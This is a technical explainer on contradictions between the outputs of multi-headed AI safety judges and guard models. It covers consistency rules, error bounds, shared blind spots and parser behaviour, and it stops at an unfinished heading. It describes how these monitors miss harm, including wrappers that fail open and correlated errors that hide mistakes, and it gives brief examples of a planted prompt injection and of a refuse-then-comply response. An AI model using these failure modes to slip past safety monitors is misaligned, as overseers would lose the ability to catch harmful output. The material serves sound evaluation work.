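# Logical consistency between the outputs of multi-headed AI safety judges

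## What safety judges with several outputs report, and when the outputs contradict

A safety judge is a model that assesses whether a prompt, a response or an action is harmful. Most are language models or classifiers built on them, and companies run them alongside the chatbots and agents whose text they check. Many return several verdicts on the same text: whether it is safe, what type of harm it contains, how severe the harm is, and why. These verdicts are logically related, but many designs don't enforce consistency between them, so a judge can label a message safe and also assign it to the violence category.

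Safety judges are most often used as filters. A guard model is a safety judge that reads the user's prompt before the chatbot does, or the chatbot's response before the user does. *SalamahBench* (2026) describes both uses, along with guards that classify a response token by token while the chatbot is still writing it. Researchers also use safety judges to score benchmarks. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) describes the usual method for AI agents. The judge reads a written policy and the agent's trajectory, which is the record of its steps, and returns safe or unsafe. Benchmark builders then treat that verdict as the truth about the agent. A monitor is a safety judge that watches an agent as it works. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents one that checks each tool call before the agent executes it.

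A bare safe/unsafe verdict, the flag, is enough to block a message but not to decide what to do next. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide advises developers to start with the flag and then use the categories (the types of harm) and their scores for logging, routing, audit trails and human review. For example, a suicidal message and a bomb recipe are both unsafe, but they should go to different reviewers. Severity, a verdict on an ordered scale of how harmful the content is, is useful because operators tolerate different levels of harm. A crime-fiction site can accept violence that a homework helper can't. Microsoft grades content as safe, low, medium or high in each of four categories (hate, sexual, violence, self-harm), and the customer picks the level at which flagging starts in each.

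People who repair agents also want a diagnosis, so *ATBench* (2026) sorts unsafe trajectories by where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm followed. The system in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) passes the judge's short written explanation to the chatbot, placing it before the user's prompt whenever the label is anything other than plainly harmless.

Each verdict in such a report is an output field. Some judges generate their fields as text, while others compute each field with a separate head, a small output layer that takes a shared internal representation as input.

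### Four consistency rules

Take an invented case. Someone sends the message "Pay by Friday or I'll come round and break your hands." A safety judge with a five-level severity scale, on which 1 means no harm, returns this record:

- Flag: safe
- Category: violence
- Severity: 4 of 5
- Reason: "The sender threatens to injure the recipient over a debt."

Saying exactly what has gone wrong requires consistency rules, which specify which combinations of verdicts can be true together. U stands for "the flag is unsafe", C for the set of categories the judge names, and s for the severity.

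| Rule | In words | In notation | The invented record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category rule | The flag is unsafe if and only if the judge names a category | U ⇔ C ≠ ∅ | Broken: safe, but C = {violence} |
| Severity rule | The flag is unsafe if and only if severity is above the lowest level | U ⇔ s > 1 | Broken: safe, but s = 4 |
| Subcategory rule | Naming a subcategory implies naming its parent | c ∈ C ⇒ parent(c) ∈ C | Not broken: the record names no subcategory |
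| Reason rule | The written reason supports the flag | reason supports U if U holds, and not-U otherwise | Broken: the reason describes a threat |

A contradiction is a set of verdicts on the same item that breaks a consistency rule, and a report that breaks none is coherent. The contradiction rate is the share of judged items whose verdicts break at least one stated rule, so the invented record counts once even though it breaks three rules. Coherent verdicts can still be wrong. If the judge had returned "safe", no category, severity 1 and "a friendly reminder about a debt", it would have broken no rule but missed the threat.

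Because the category rule is an "if and only if", it excludes both a safe text with a category and an unsafe text without one. Three yes/no facts (is the flag unsafe, is there a category, is severity above 1) can combine in eight ways, but once the severity rule is added, only all yes and all no are coherent. The invented record's answers are no, yes and yes, so an auditor who compared only its category with its severity would miss the contradiction.

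A short program can check the category, severity and subcategory rules by comparing fields. Checking the reason rule requires reading the explanation. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* used another language model to determine whether each explanation was semantically consistent with its label. Any count of violations of the reason rule obtained this way is affected by that model's mistakes.

### Strict rules and expectations

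Some rules are strict because they follow from the definitions in the judge's policy. Others are expectations that usually hold, and an exception to one is not an error. The same statement can be a strict rule under one policy and false under another.

The category rule is strict in OpenAI's *Moderations* reference page, which defines the flag as whether any category is flagged. It is also strict in *ProGuard* (2025), a guard for text and images that gives no category when the prompt and response are both safe and must give one when either is unsafe. If no listed category fits, the ProGuard model generates a new category name. Otherwise, "unsafe, no category" could be a correct output for a harm missing from the taxonomy, and the requirement that unsafe content have a category would be only an expectation.

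Under the policy in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), a text is unsafe only if it is of high severity in at least one category. News and statistics about self-harm belong to the self-harm category at low severity, so the correct report for them is "safe, self-harm". But the policy recognises only high severity for child sexual exploitation, so naming that category does imply that the text is unsafe.

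The severity rule also depends on the thresholds the operator chooses. Under Microsoft's scheme, a customer who sets the violence threshold at medium will see low-severity violence pass without a flag, and the outputs are still consistent. In general, U holds if and only if s_c ≥ t_c for at least one category c, where s_c is the severity in that category and t_c is the operator's threshold for it. The version in the table sets every threshold to 2. If an operator flags only level 5, "safe, violence, severity 4" is consistent.

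OpenAI's moderation guide defines "illicit/violent" as the same content as "illicit" with violence or weapons added, so the subcategory rule holds without exception. But the reference page's definition also covers advice on obtaining any weapon. Advice on lawfully buying a hunting rifle fits that wording but doesn't obviously fit the parent category, which concerns wrongdoing. An auditor has to settle which definition applies before counting violations of the rule.

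Two verdicts can therefore contradict each other only under the same policy. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one covering the same risks, their judges changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe. The new verdicts don't contradict the old ones because they were made under a different policy.

### Combinations that only look contradictory

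When a judge labels a prompt harmful and its response safe, the two labels don't contradict each other, because they apply to different items. This combination is the most frequent false alarm in checks for contradictions, and it is the normal outcome for a harmful prompt. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) put about 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight chatbots and collected 41,944 prompt-response pairs. About 53% of the prompts were labelled malicious, but only 1,535 responses (3.66%) were harmful. Even if all of those were responses to malicious prompts, at least 93% of the responses to such prompts were safe. The prompt and response labels agreed on only 50.46% of pairs, partly because "malicious" in two of the four prompt sources meant attempted prompt injection (smuggling instructions into a model's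 input), not a request for harmful content.

ProGuard reports on both the prompt and the response but gives a single category to the whole exchange, so "response safe, category violence" is coherent whenever the prompt was unsafe. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *WildGuard* describes a guard model that reports separately whether the request is harmful, whether the response is a refusal and whether the response is harmful. Mozilla.ai's software then combines these outputs into one overall verdict, and the exchange fails if either the request or the response is harmful. If a model refuses a request for help making a bomb, the exchange therefore fails overall even though the guard model reports "harmful response: no".

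A response can also refuse and then comply. For example, "I can't help you break into a house. Burglars generally start with the back door, because..." begins with a refusal but then gives burglary advice. A judge that labels this response as both a refusal and harmful is correct. Refusals are expected to be harmless, but they don't have to be. OpenAI warns developers of a related exception, that a refusal can still trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content.

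Qwen3Guard, described in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025), has a third label between safe and unsafe, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on the application. *SalamahBench* notes that a guard may attach a harm category to controversial prompts as well as unsafe ones, so "controversial, violence" is consistent. The category rule for such a judge should be "a category implies that the label is not safe". Contradictions can arise when an operator reduces the three labels to two. The Qwen Team evaluates its model in a strict mode, which counts controversial as unsafe, and a loose mode, which counts it as safe. If an operator adopts the loose mode and keeps the category field, "controversial, violence" becomes "safe, violence", which introduces a contradiction that was not in the judge's original output.

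The StepGuard monitor for agents reports both whether a source of risk is present and whether the agent's conduct is safe. Zheng and colleagues state that the two are not equivalent, because an agent may recognise the risk and handle it correctly. For example, if a web page contains a planted instruction to email out a password file, and the agent ignores it and carries on, the correct output is "risk source present, safe".

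### Contradiction, disagreement and instability

"Inconsistency" can refer to three different failings: contradiction within one report, disagreement between judges about the same item, and instability, where one judge returns different verdicts on the same item in repeated runs.

For *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six judges for six yes/no verdicts on each response, including safety, refusal, helpfulness and warnings, with a one-line reason for each. They came across a contradiction incidentally, while reading a sample of one judge's reports by hand. In several reports (the paper gives no count), the reasons given under helpfulness or warnings mentioned a safety violation, but the safety verdict was "safe".

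The six judges' safety verdicts matched 74% of the time on English responses that gave advice in regulated fields such as finance or made automated decisions about people. Corrected for chance, that agreement was −0.04, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.60 on violence and other overt harms. Weng and colleagues, whose judges rated agent trajectories, found that pairs of judges agreed on 63% to 88% of items.

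Rerunning an identical prompt can measure a judge's instability. Weng and colleagues ran each item three times at temperature 0, which removes deliberate randomness, and between 0.7% and 6.8% of the paired verdicts differed, depending on the judge. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a mean flip rate of 13.6% for general-purpose judges, but their task was to pick the better of two answers, not to judge safety. Changes of verdict under translation or paraphrase also count as instability, since they too are found by comparing several runs of one judge.

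None of these failings implies another. Two judges can disagree about every borderline joke while each produces a coherent report, and a perfectly stable judge can contradict itself in the same way every time. In the advice set, GPT-4o-Mini's safety verdicts matched across all six languages on every item, but this does not show whether any "safe" verdict came with a reason describing harm. Finding a contradiction that recurs in every run requires comparing the fields within a report, not just comparing runs.

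### Scores, thresholds, precision, recall and F1

Many verdicts are based on a score, usually a number between 0 and 1 that expresses the model's confidence. The verdict is yes if the score is at or above a threshold, and no otherwise. OpenAI's guide shows the output for a frame from a war film, in which "violence" scores 0.86 and is flagged, while "violence/graphic" scores 0.38 and is not. In the same output, "harassment/threatening" scores 0.0022 and its parent category "harassment" scores 0.0012, although a subcategory should not score higher than its parent. These two scores may mean little, since the harassment categories cover only text and the input was an image. Both are also far too low to be flagged, so the verdicts are consistent, but a threshold between them would break the subcategory rule by flagging "harassment/threatening" and not "harassment".

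To measure how well a flag performs, researchers compare it with trusted labels. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful items that the judge flags. Raising the threshold can only lower recall or leave it unchanged, and it usually raises precision. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a judge cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything. Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned the guard model Llama Guard 3 on their prompt-response pairs and chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on validation data. They then tested it on 6,998 further pairs, of which about 249 were harmful. Precision was 0.749, recall 0.876 and F1 0.807. The guard flagged about 291 pairs, of which 218 were harmful and 73 were not, and it missed about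 31 harmful ones. A judge that called every pair safe would have missed every harmful pair and still been right 96% of the time, so accuracy would have been a poor measure.

F1 depends on the policy used to label the data. On the prompts of Aegis, a dataset with strict labels, the largest Qwen3Guard model scores an F1 of 91.4 (out of 100) in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's more permissive moderation dataset, it scores higher in loose mode (81.3) than in strict mode (68.8). F1 for the flag also measures only the flag, so a judge could score 90 while naming a harm category for half of the texts it calls safe.

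## What a contradiction proves about error, in theory

An auditor who sees the report "safe, violence, severity 4" can tell without reading the message that at least one of the verdicts is wrong. This follows if the policy assigns each message exactly one correct report and every correct report satisfies the consistency rules. A report that breaks a rule then can't be the correct one, so at least one of its verdicts must be wrong.

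Let y be the correct verdicts on an item, ŷ the judge's verdicts, and R the set of reports that obey the rules. If y ∈ R and ŷ ∉ R, then ŷ ≠ y, so the judge is wrong on at least one output field k (ŷ_k ≠ y_k). The proof assumes nothing about how the judge works or how accurate it is, and it doesn't require the item to be labelled.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, apply this reasoning to models whose answers people can't easily check. A forecasting model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If the second number is lower, at least one forecast is wrong. Fluri and colleagues mostly test rules that hold without exception, so that every violation is a real mistake, and accept that they will find fewer mistakes. For a safety judge, this means counting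 only violations of strict rules, not of expectations.

The proof doesn't show which verdict is wrong. The category and severity rules require either all three verdicts to indicate harm or none of them to, so in the record above, either the flag is wrong or the category and severity are both wrong. For the debt threat, the flag was wrong. But if the message had been "I broke my hand, so I can't pay until Friday", the same record would have had a correct flag and the wrong category and severity. Blaming the flag because the other two verdicts disagree with it is a guess about which mistake is more likely.

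### A lower bound on error, without labels

Let c be the contradiction rate and e_k the error rate of head k, meaning the share of items on which its verdict is wrong. Then:

c ≤ P(at least one verdict is wrong) ≤ e₁ + e₂ + … + e_K

The first inequality follows from applying the proof above to every item. The second holds because the sum counts an item once for each wrong verdict on it. If a judge with two heads contradicts itself on 6% of a million unlabelled messages, its two error rates add up to at least 6%, so at least one of them is 3% or more. The bound doesn't set a minimum error rate for the flag alone, since the category head could be wrong in all 60,000 contradictions.

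An auditor can learn a little more by counting the two forms of contradiction separately. If the output is "safe" with a category, either the flag missed a harm or the category head raised a false alarm. If it is "unsafe" with no category, either the flag raised a false alarm or the category head missed a harm. Each count is a lower bound on the combined total of the two kinds of error that could have produced it.

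Some outputs prove more than one error. For example, if each category has its own head, a judge might return "safe, severity 1" along with both violence and harassment. At least two verdicts have to change to make that output consistent, either the flag and the severity or the two categories, so at least two are wrong. Adding up these minimum changes over all items gives a tighter lower bound on the number of wrong verdicts than counting one error per contradiction.

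*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) goes further by estimating each classifier's error rate. In one example, a system sorts noun phrases into classes such as "city" and "animal". If one classifier calls a phrase a city and another calls it an animal, at least one of them is wrong. On four datasets, the estimates came within a few percent of the true accuracy without any labels. But the method also assumes that classifiers which agree are more likely to be right, which doesn't follow from logic. An assumption like this is needed because the correct answers would still obey the category rule if each were swapped for its opposite. The judge's verdicts would be unchanged, but a head that had been right 92% of the time would now be right 8% of the time. Only the assumption that most classifiers beat chance rules out the swapped answers.

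### Coherent reports can be entirely wrong

Verdicts can be wrong without contradicting each other. A judge that labels the debt threat "safe, no category, severity 1" breaks no consistency rule, but all three verdicts are wrong.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) works out how much error can escape a consistency check. Two models judge pairs of statements of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both is wrong about one. A model that accepts "larger" and rejects "smaller" is wrong about both, but the check can't detect this because a correct model also accepts one statement and rejects the other. The paper calls this a flip. When both models accept both statements, they certainly share an error, and the paper proves that the rate of such cases is the highest lower bound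 on shared error that unlabelled verdicts can give. Adding other kinds of unlabelled data can't raise this bound without an assumption about which statements are true.

The same argument applies to a flag and a category head. With a contradiction rate of c, the sum of their error rates can be anything from c to 2 − c. It equals c if every coherent report is right, and 2 − c if every coherent report is wrong in both fields. At a contradiction rate of 6%, the sum could be anywhere from 6% to 194%. A judge bad enough to reach 194% is implausible, but ruling it out requires labels or an assumption.

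### A flag and a category head that err 8% and 10% of the time

Under the category rule, the flag and "any category" answer the same yes/no question. They contradict each other exactly when one is wrong and the other is right. (Naming the wrong category for a harmful text doesn't count as an error here.) If b is the share of items on which both are wrong, then:

c = e₁ + e₂ − 2b

Let the flag be wrong on 8% of items and the category head on 10%. Their error rates add up to 18% whatever happens, but the contradiction rate depends on how far the errors fall on the same items. The overlap b can't exceed the smaller error rate, 8%, and in this case it can be as low as zero. If the errors are independent, b is 0.08 × 0.10, or 0.8%. More generally, if ρ is the correlation between the two heads' errors:

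b = e₁e₂ + ρ √(e₁(1 − e₁) e₂(1 − e₂))

The table gives the results per 1,000 items. Its third row uses a correlation of 0.56, which Hossain, Yousefi and Lim measured between judges built on leading commercial models (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*, 2026).

| Overlap of errors | Only the flag wrong | Only the category head wrong | Both wrong | Contradictions | Share of coherent items that are wrong |
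|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 100 | 0 | 180 | 0% |
| Independent errors | 72 | 92 | 8 | 164 | 1.0% |
| Correlation 0.56 | 26 | 46 | 54 | 73 | 5.8% |
| As much as possible | 0 | 20 | 80 | 20 | 8.2% |

The flag is wrong on 80 items in every row and the category head on 100, so each head's accuracy stays the same. Yet the contradiction rate falls from 18% to 2%. Someone choosing a judge by its contradiction rate would choose the last row, which is the worst choice for an operator who sends contradictory reports to human reviewers. The reviewers would see 72 of the flag's 80 mistakes if the two heads' errors were independent, 26 if the errors had a correlation of 0.56, and none if they overlapped as much as possible.

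If a judge's two heads each err independently on 1% of items, the judge contradicts itself on about 2% of items. The same contradiction rate can occur when the flag is wrong on 8% of items, if the heads mostly err on the same ones. An auditor who assumes independent errors and equally good heads will infer an error rate of 1% in both cases. Gorbett and colleagues found a similar failure in real data when they tried a classic method for estimating error from agreement, which assumes that errors are independent once the true label is fixed. On a set of film reviews, the method's estimate was meant to be an upper bound on shared error, but it fell below the measured rate for most pairs of models.

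A fall in the contradiction rate can also reflect better judgment. When Fluri and colleagues let a chess engine search eight times as many positions per move, which makes it stronger, the rate of inconsistent evaluations fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6. But the contradiction rate alone doesn't show whether a judge has improved or its heads have come to share more blind spots.

### How much errors overlap in practice

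Heads in one model depend on the same internal representation. If that representation doesn't encode a threat written in slang, no head can detect it. In *Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction*, Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues (2020) tested an image classifier with several heads on one shared body and found that the heads' predictions were nearly identical on all test images, so separate output layers don't by themselves make errors independent. Safety heads have more room to disagree, because a flag head and a category head learn different labels, while the heads in that experiment all learned the same one.

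Even separate models share many errors. Hossain and colleagues asked judges to pick the better of two responses and compared the picks with trusted labels. Across ten judges made from five open-weight models, the mean correlation between errors was 0.21. Three judges from different companies (GPT, Claude and Grok models) were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. On pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the three averaged 71% accuracy and the correlation between their errors was 0.60. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that all nine judges on a panel were wrong on 51 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

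These studies compare different models, not heads within one judge. The nearest evidence on heads comes from Gorbett and colleagues, who also tested linear probes. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, much like a head. They trained the probes on both statements of each pair, which pushed the probes towards consistent answers. On RTE, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, both members of a typical pair of models accepted both statements 20.6% of the time in their own yes/no answers and 1.4% of the time with one type of probe. They accepted the same false statement 32.9% and 12.3% of the time, respectively. Certified errors were therefore about 15 times rarer with the probe, but actual shared errors were less than three times rarer. Part of the gap arose because the models' own answers leaned towards yes, which made them more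 likely to accept both statements. After the researchers corrected for this, contradictions exposed 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the models' answers and 5% to 77% of those in the probes, depending on the dataset and the type of probe.

Gorbett and colleagues' results suggest that taking the flag from one family of models and the category from another would do little to solve the problem. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models got wrong fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other type, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Much of the overlap would remain even if errors were independent, because two inaccurate models will sometimes be wrong about the same statement by chance.

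### Contradictions that thresholds create

A judge can also contradict itself when its probabilities are coherent. Suppose a message fits at most one of three categories, and the judge gives a probability of 0.25 each to violence, self-harm, illegal activity and nothing harmful. The message is unsafe if any category applies, so the probability of "unsafe" is 0.75. With a threshold of 0.5 for every verdict, the judge flags the message as unsafe but assigns it no category, which breaks the category rule.

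In a raffle with 1,000 tickets, it is likewise reasonable to predict that any single ticket will lose and that some ticket will win, although these predictions can't all be true. The problem gets worse as the number of categories grows. If a judge assigns a probability of 0.08 to each of twelve mutually exclusive categories of harm, the total probability that the text is harmful is 0.96, even though every category is far below 0.5.

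By one reasonable standard, "unsafe, no category" is the best report available in the three-category case. *Reliable Multi-label Classification* (2019) gives the formula for the expected number of wrong verdicts: add 1 − p for every verdict of yes and p for every verdict of no, where p is the probability that yes is correct. A threshold of 0.5 minimises this sum. The results for the example are:

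| Report | Expected number of wrong verdicts | Chance that every verdict is right |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, no category | 1.0 | 0 |
| Unsafe, violence | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Safe, no category | 1.5 | 0.25 |

The contradictory report, which flags the message as harmful but names no category, always contains exactly one mistake. If the message is harmful, the category is missing, and if it is harmless, the flag is wrong. Each coherent report is either entirely right or wrong in two places. *A Flexible Class of Dependence-aware Multi-Label Loss Functions* (Hüllermeier, Wever and colleagues, 2020) describes the general choice between two goals. Thresholding each label separately minimises the expected share of wrong labels, while choosing the most probable combination maximises the chance that every label is right. A contradiction of this form therefore proves an error in the verdicts, but it is no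 evidence that the underlying probabilities are bad, because they may be split among several categories of harm.

The reverse contradiction, "safe, violence", can't arise from coherent probabilities if every verdict has the same threshold. Under a strict category rule, every violent text is unsafe, so "unsafe" is at least as probable as "violence". If the probability of "violence" reaches the threshold, so does the probability of "unsafe".

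Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2021), in *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints*, state the general version for classes and subclasses. If a subclass never scores higher than its parent, the model can't predict the subclass without the parent at any threshold shared by both. A subclass can still score higher than its parent without causing a contradiction if the threshold doesn't fall between the two scores, as with the harassment scores for OpenAI's war-film frame.

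A report of "safe, violence" therefore has fewer possible causes than "unsafe, no category". One is unequal thresholds. If "violence" and "unsafe" both have a probability of 0.4, and the operator sets the threshold at 0.3 for categories and 0.5 for the unsafe flag, the judge returns the category without the flag. The other is that the scores are not coherent probabilities, which can easily happen when separate heads produce them. Designers can repair such scores before applying thresholds.

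### Where the proof stops

The argument depends on the premise that the correct verdicts obey the rule. Gorbett and colleagues note that their guarantee fails completely, rather than just weakening, when a pair of statements is badly formed, with both true or both false. Likewise, if the consistency rule is false, a count of contradictions no longer guarantees any errors.

Ambiguous policies put the premise in doubt because an item may have no single correct report. *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) reports about 74% agreement among the annotators of its safety dataset, who could mark unclear cases "Needs Caution". In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), 27.5% of prompts received a different safe/unsafe label when annotators relabelled them.

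If the question "How do burglars choose a house?" is read as coming from a worried homeowner, the correct report is "safe, no category". On another reading, the correct report is "unsafe, criminal planning". A judge that returns "safe, criminal planning" has taken its flag from the first reading and its category from the second. Each verdict is defensible, but the report as a whole fits neither reading. Still, if every acceptable reading obeys the rule, at least one verdict is wrong under whichever reading the auditor adopts.

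*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) describes a similar limit for an alarm that compares two graders. The alarm goes off when no possible answer key would let both graders meet a required accuracy. This may happen because the graders are bad or because the test has no valid answer key.

The labels used for training and testing can break the rule too. For the responses in *Aegis2.0*, Ghosh and colleagues asked three language models to label each response safe or unsafe and, if unsafe, to list the categories. They took the majority on safe/unsafe and the union of the categories. If one model answers "unsafe, violence" and the other two answer "safe", the combined label is "safe, violence", unless a later step removes the category. The thresholds are unequal again, since a category needs only one vote in three but an unsafe flag needs two. *Triaging Threats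 to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) describes a stricter procedure, whose first round of labelling accepts a label only when three models agree on both the flag and the categories.

Majority votes on every label can also produce contradictions, but only some kinds. According to TensorFlow's dataset catalogue, each label in a set of Wikipedia comments records whether most annotators applied it. Suppose the same annotators answer every question, and everyone who marks a comment with a subtype, such as "threat", also marks it as "toxic". A majority for any subtype then guarantees a majority for "toxic", although a comment can have a majority for "toxic" without a majority for any subtype. The sample record on Hugging Face's page for the dataset has "toxic" at 0 and "identity_hate" at 1. The record contains placeholder text, so it isn't evidence about any real comment, but majority votes by such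 annotators could not have produced that combination.

If the reference labels themselves break the consistency rule, a judge that reproduced them perfectly would contradict itself and still have a measured error rate of zero. The corrected bound accounts for these labels. If the judge contradicts itself on a share c of items and the labels break the rule on a share v, the heads' error rates measured against those labels add up to at least c − v. With contradictions on 6% of items and broken labels on 4%, the lower bound on total error falls from 6% to 2%.

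The last gap arises when the flag and the categories come from different policies. This can easily happen by accident, because public safety datasets differ in their labels, level of detail and criteria, and *DT-Guard* (2026) notes that some contain only a safe/unsafe label. A designer might train the flag head on one of these safe/unsafe datasets and the category head on another dataset that has categories. If the flag's policy permits violent fiction and the category policy counts it as violence, "safe, violence" is the correct output for a murder scene, and no rule connects the two heads. *DT-Guard* and *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* both describe relabelling their collected data under one taxonomy before training. Without that step, an auditor would have to compare the two policies and work out which combinations they jointly rule out before counting any report as a contradiction.

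## Which contradictions each model design allows

Even if all of a judge's training labels follow one policy, its verdicts can contradict each other, and the judge's design determines which contradictions are possible. For example, the safe/unsafe flag can conflict with the harm categories if separate heads produce them, but not if software computes the flag from the categories. The evidence here comes from published architectures, training losses (the quantities that training minimises) and interface documents, and it doesn't include contradiction rates. A design that permits "safe, violence" might return it once in ten texts or once in ten million, and finding the rate requires counting real outputs.

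### Judges that write their verdicts in sequence

Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta, is trained to write "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if the text is unsafe, to list the violated categories on the second (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023, *Llama Guard*). Qwen3Guard-Gen, the text-writing version of Qwen3Guard, writes the safety label on one line and the categories on the next, which should read "None" if the content is safe. When it judges a response, it adds a line on whether the response is a refusal. OmniGuard judges text, images, video and audio (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025, *OMNIGUARD*). It gives a label, then the categories, then a written critique that explains the label.

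A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. For a flag followed by categories, this means:

P(flag, categories | text) = P(flag | text) × P(categories | text, flag)

The last factor favours coherence. If "safe" is always followed by "None" or by nothing in the training data, the model learns to give any other continuation a low probability. But the probability doesn't fall to zero, so the contradiction rate is:

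c = P(safe) × P(a category | safe) + P(unsafe) × P(no category | unsafe)

Suppose a judge labels 95% of texts safe but assigns a category to 0.1% of those, and labels the other 5% unsafe but omits the category for 1% of those. It then contradicts itself on about 0.15% of all texts. These figures are invented, and no actual values have been published for any of the three designs.

Llama Guard's prompt lists the categories to check. For some training examples, Inan and colleagues deleted from the list every category that the text violated and changed the label to "safe". This ties the flag to the categories, because the model had to learn that "unsafe" means "violates something on this list", which is the category rule.

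OmniGuard's loss is the sum of one term for the label, one for the categories and one for the critique, with no term for contradictions between them. A contradictory report still raises the loss, because at least one of its fields is wrong. But when a report labels a violent text "safe", it has one wrong field if it lists violence as a category and two if it lists no category, so the loss doesn't favour the consistent report.

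Standard next-token training, which both Qwen3Guard-Gen and OmniGuard use, also does not prepare the model for its own labelling mistakes, because during training the model always predicts the categories after the correct label. If it later mislabels a violent text as "safe", the text supports the category "violence" but the label supports "None", and the training data contain no examples of that conflict.

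If the model follows its label, a mistake in the label carries over to the categories. Suppose Llama Guard gives "safe" a probability of 0.55 and "unsafe" 0.45 for the debt threat. It writes "safe" and stops, so the output doesn't show that it might have named violence with near certainty after writing "unsafe". A separate category head could have produced "safe, violence", and the contradiction would have alerted the operator. Writing the label and categories in sequence can therefore reduce contradictions by making their errors fall on the same items, without making the label more accurate.

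The same thing can happen with written reasons. Zhu and colleagues gave larger models the correct label and categories and had them write the training critiques. OmniGuard thus learned to justify whatever label precedes the critique, probably including wrong ones. The label comes first in the output, so the critique can't have influenced it, although Zhu and colleagues call the critique an intermediate representation of the decision process. Training with critiques raised the average F1 on text to 77.2, from 75.7 with labels alone, but F1 measures the accuracy of the labels, not whether the critiques support them.

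The guard in *AdaGuard* (2026) writes its analysis before it lists the policy rules that the content violates, so the analysis can affect the verdict. Its report has no separate flag, and software can only derive one by checking whether the list is empty, so the report can't break the category rule. The model could still describe a violation in the analysis and then list no rules. That response would be valid, because the conditions only require any listed rules to come from the policy, in the policy's order and without repeats.

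*SentGuard* (2026) describes a guard that checks a response while the chatbot is still writing it. The guard gives its answer (safe, uncertain or unsafe) before the risk level and categories so that software can act on the answer immediately. If the guard answers "safe" and then gives a high risk level, the software may already have let the text through.

A model can also learn to contradict itself from its training labels. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes using several language models to label the data, with a vote on the safety label and a separate choice of the most frequent category. If two of five models answer "safe, None" and the other three answer "unsafe" but name three different categories, a simple majority gives "unsafe", while the most frequent category is "None". The Qwen Team later relabelled texts as controversial if a stricter and a looser model disagreed. A text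 first labelled safe would have had no category, and the report describes no step for adding one.

Finally, an operator can introduce a contradiction by applying a threshold to the model's score. Inan and colleagues use the probability that Llama Guard's first token is "unsafe" as its score. If that probability is 0.4 and the threshold is 0.3, the operator flags the content as unsafe. But if the model writes the more probable token, it writes "safe" and names no category.

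### What software does with a malformed report

A parser is a program that converts the model's text into fields. If the model stops early or writes something unexpected, the parser still has to return a result. A parser that fails closed treats an unreadable report as unsafe, while one that fails open treats it as safe.

Mozilla.ai's open-source guardrail library handles outputs with no safety label differently depending on the model. Its documentation page *Qwen3Guard* describes a wrapper, code that runs the model and converts its output to a standard format. If the wrapper finds no safety label, it marks the text as not valid and records a parse failure. According to the library's page *Llama Guard*, text checked by that model is not valid if the model's output contains the word "unsafe", and valid otherwise. The text therefore passes even if the output is empty or reads "I can't assess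 this conversation".

Contradictions can still occur when a wrapper fails closed. The Qwen3Guard wrapper decides validity from the safety label alone and reports the categories separately. If the model writes "safe" and then "violent", the wrapper accepts the output as valid and reports "safe" with violence in the category list. If the output breaks off after "unsafe", the wrapper can still read the label, so it records "unsafe" with no category, even though the model might have named one on the next line.

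The Llama Guard wrapper may hide contradictions. According to its documentation, the category list is empty when the verdict is safe. If the code enforces this and the model outputs "safe" followed by a category code, the operator would see only an ordinary "safe" verdict.

An auditor who has only the parsed records can therefore miscount both kinds of contradiction. Parse failures look like "unsafe, no category" unless the auditor excludes them. The Qwen3Guard wrapper also adds a refusal entry to the category list when it checks a response, so a safe response can have a non-empty list that contains no harm category. The operator can avoid both errors by keeping the model's original text, which both wrappers return.

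Reading a verdict from token probabilities instead of text can give a wrong result if the verdict is at a different position. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) first read one guard's verdict at the first output token, but that guard writes two newlines before its verdict. As a result, the measured block rate was zero for a guard that blocks almost everything. The paper then began checking the total probability of the two label tokens at the position it read, and treated a total well below 1 as a format failure.

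A third option is to return no verdict. OpenAI warns developers that when they request moderation alongside a generated response, the result may contain an error instead of scores. Its sample code stops when that happens. Returning an error avoids inventing a verdict, but the developer still has to decide whether to show the response.

### Parallel heads and the masked category loss

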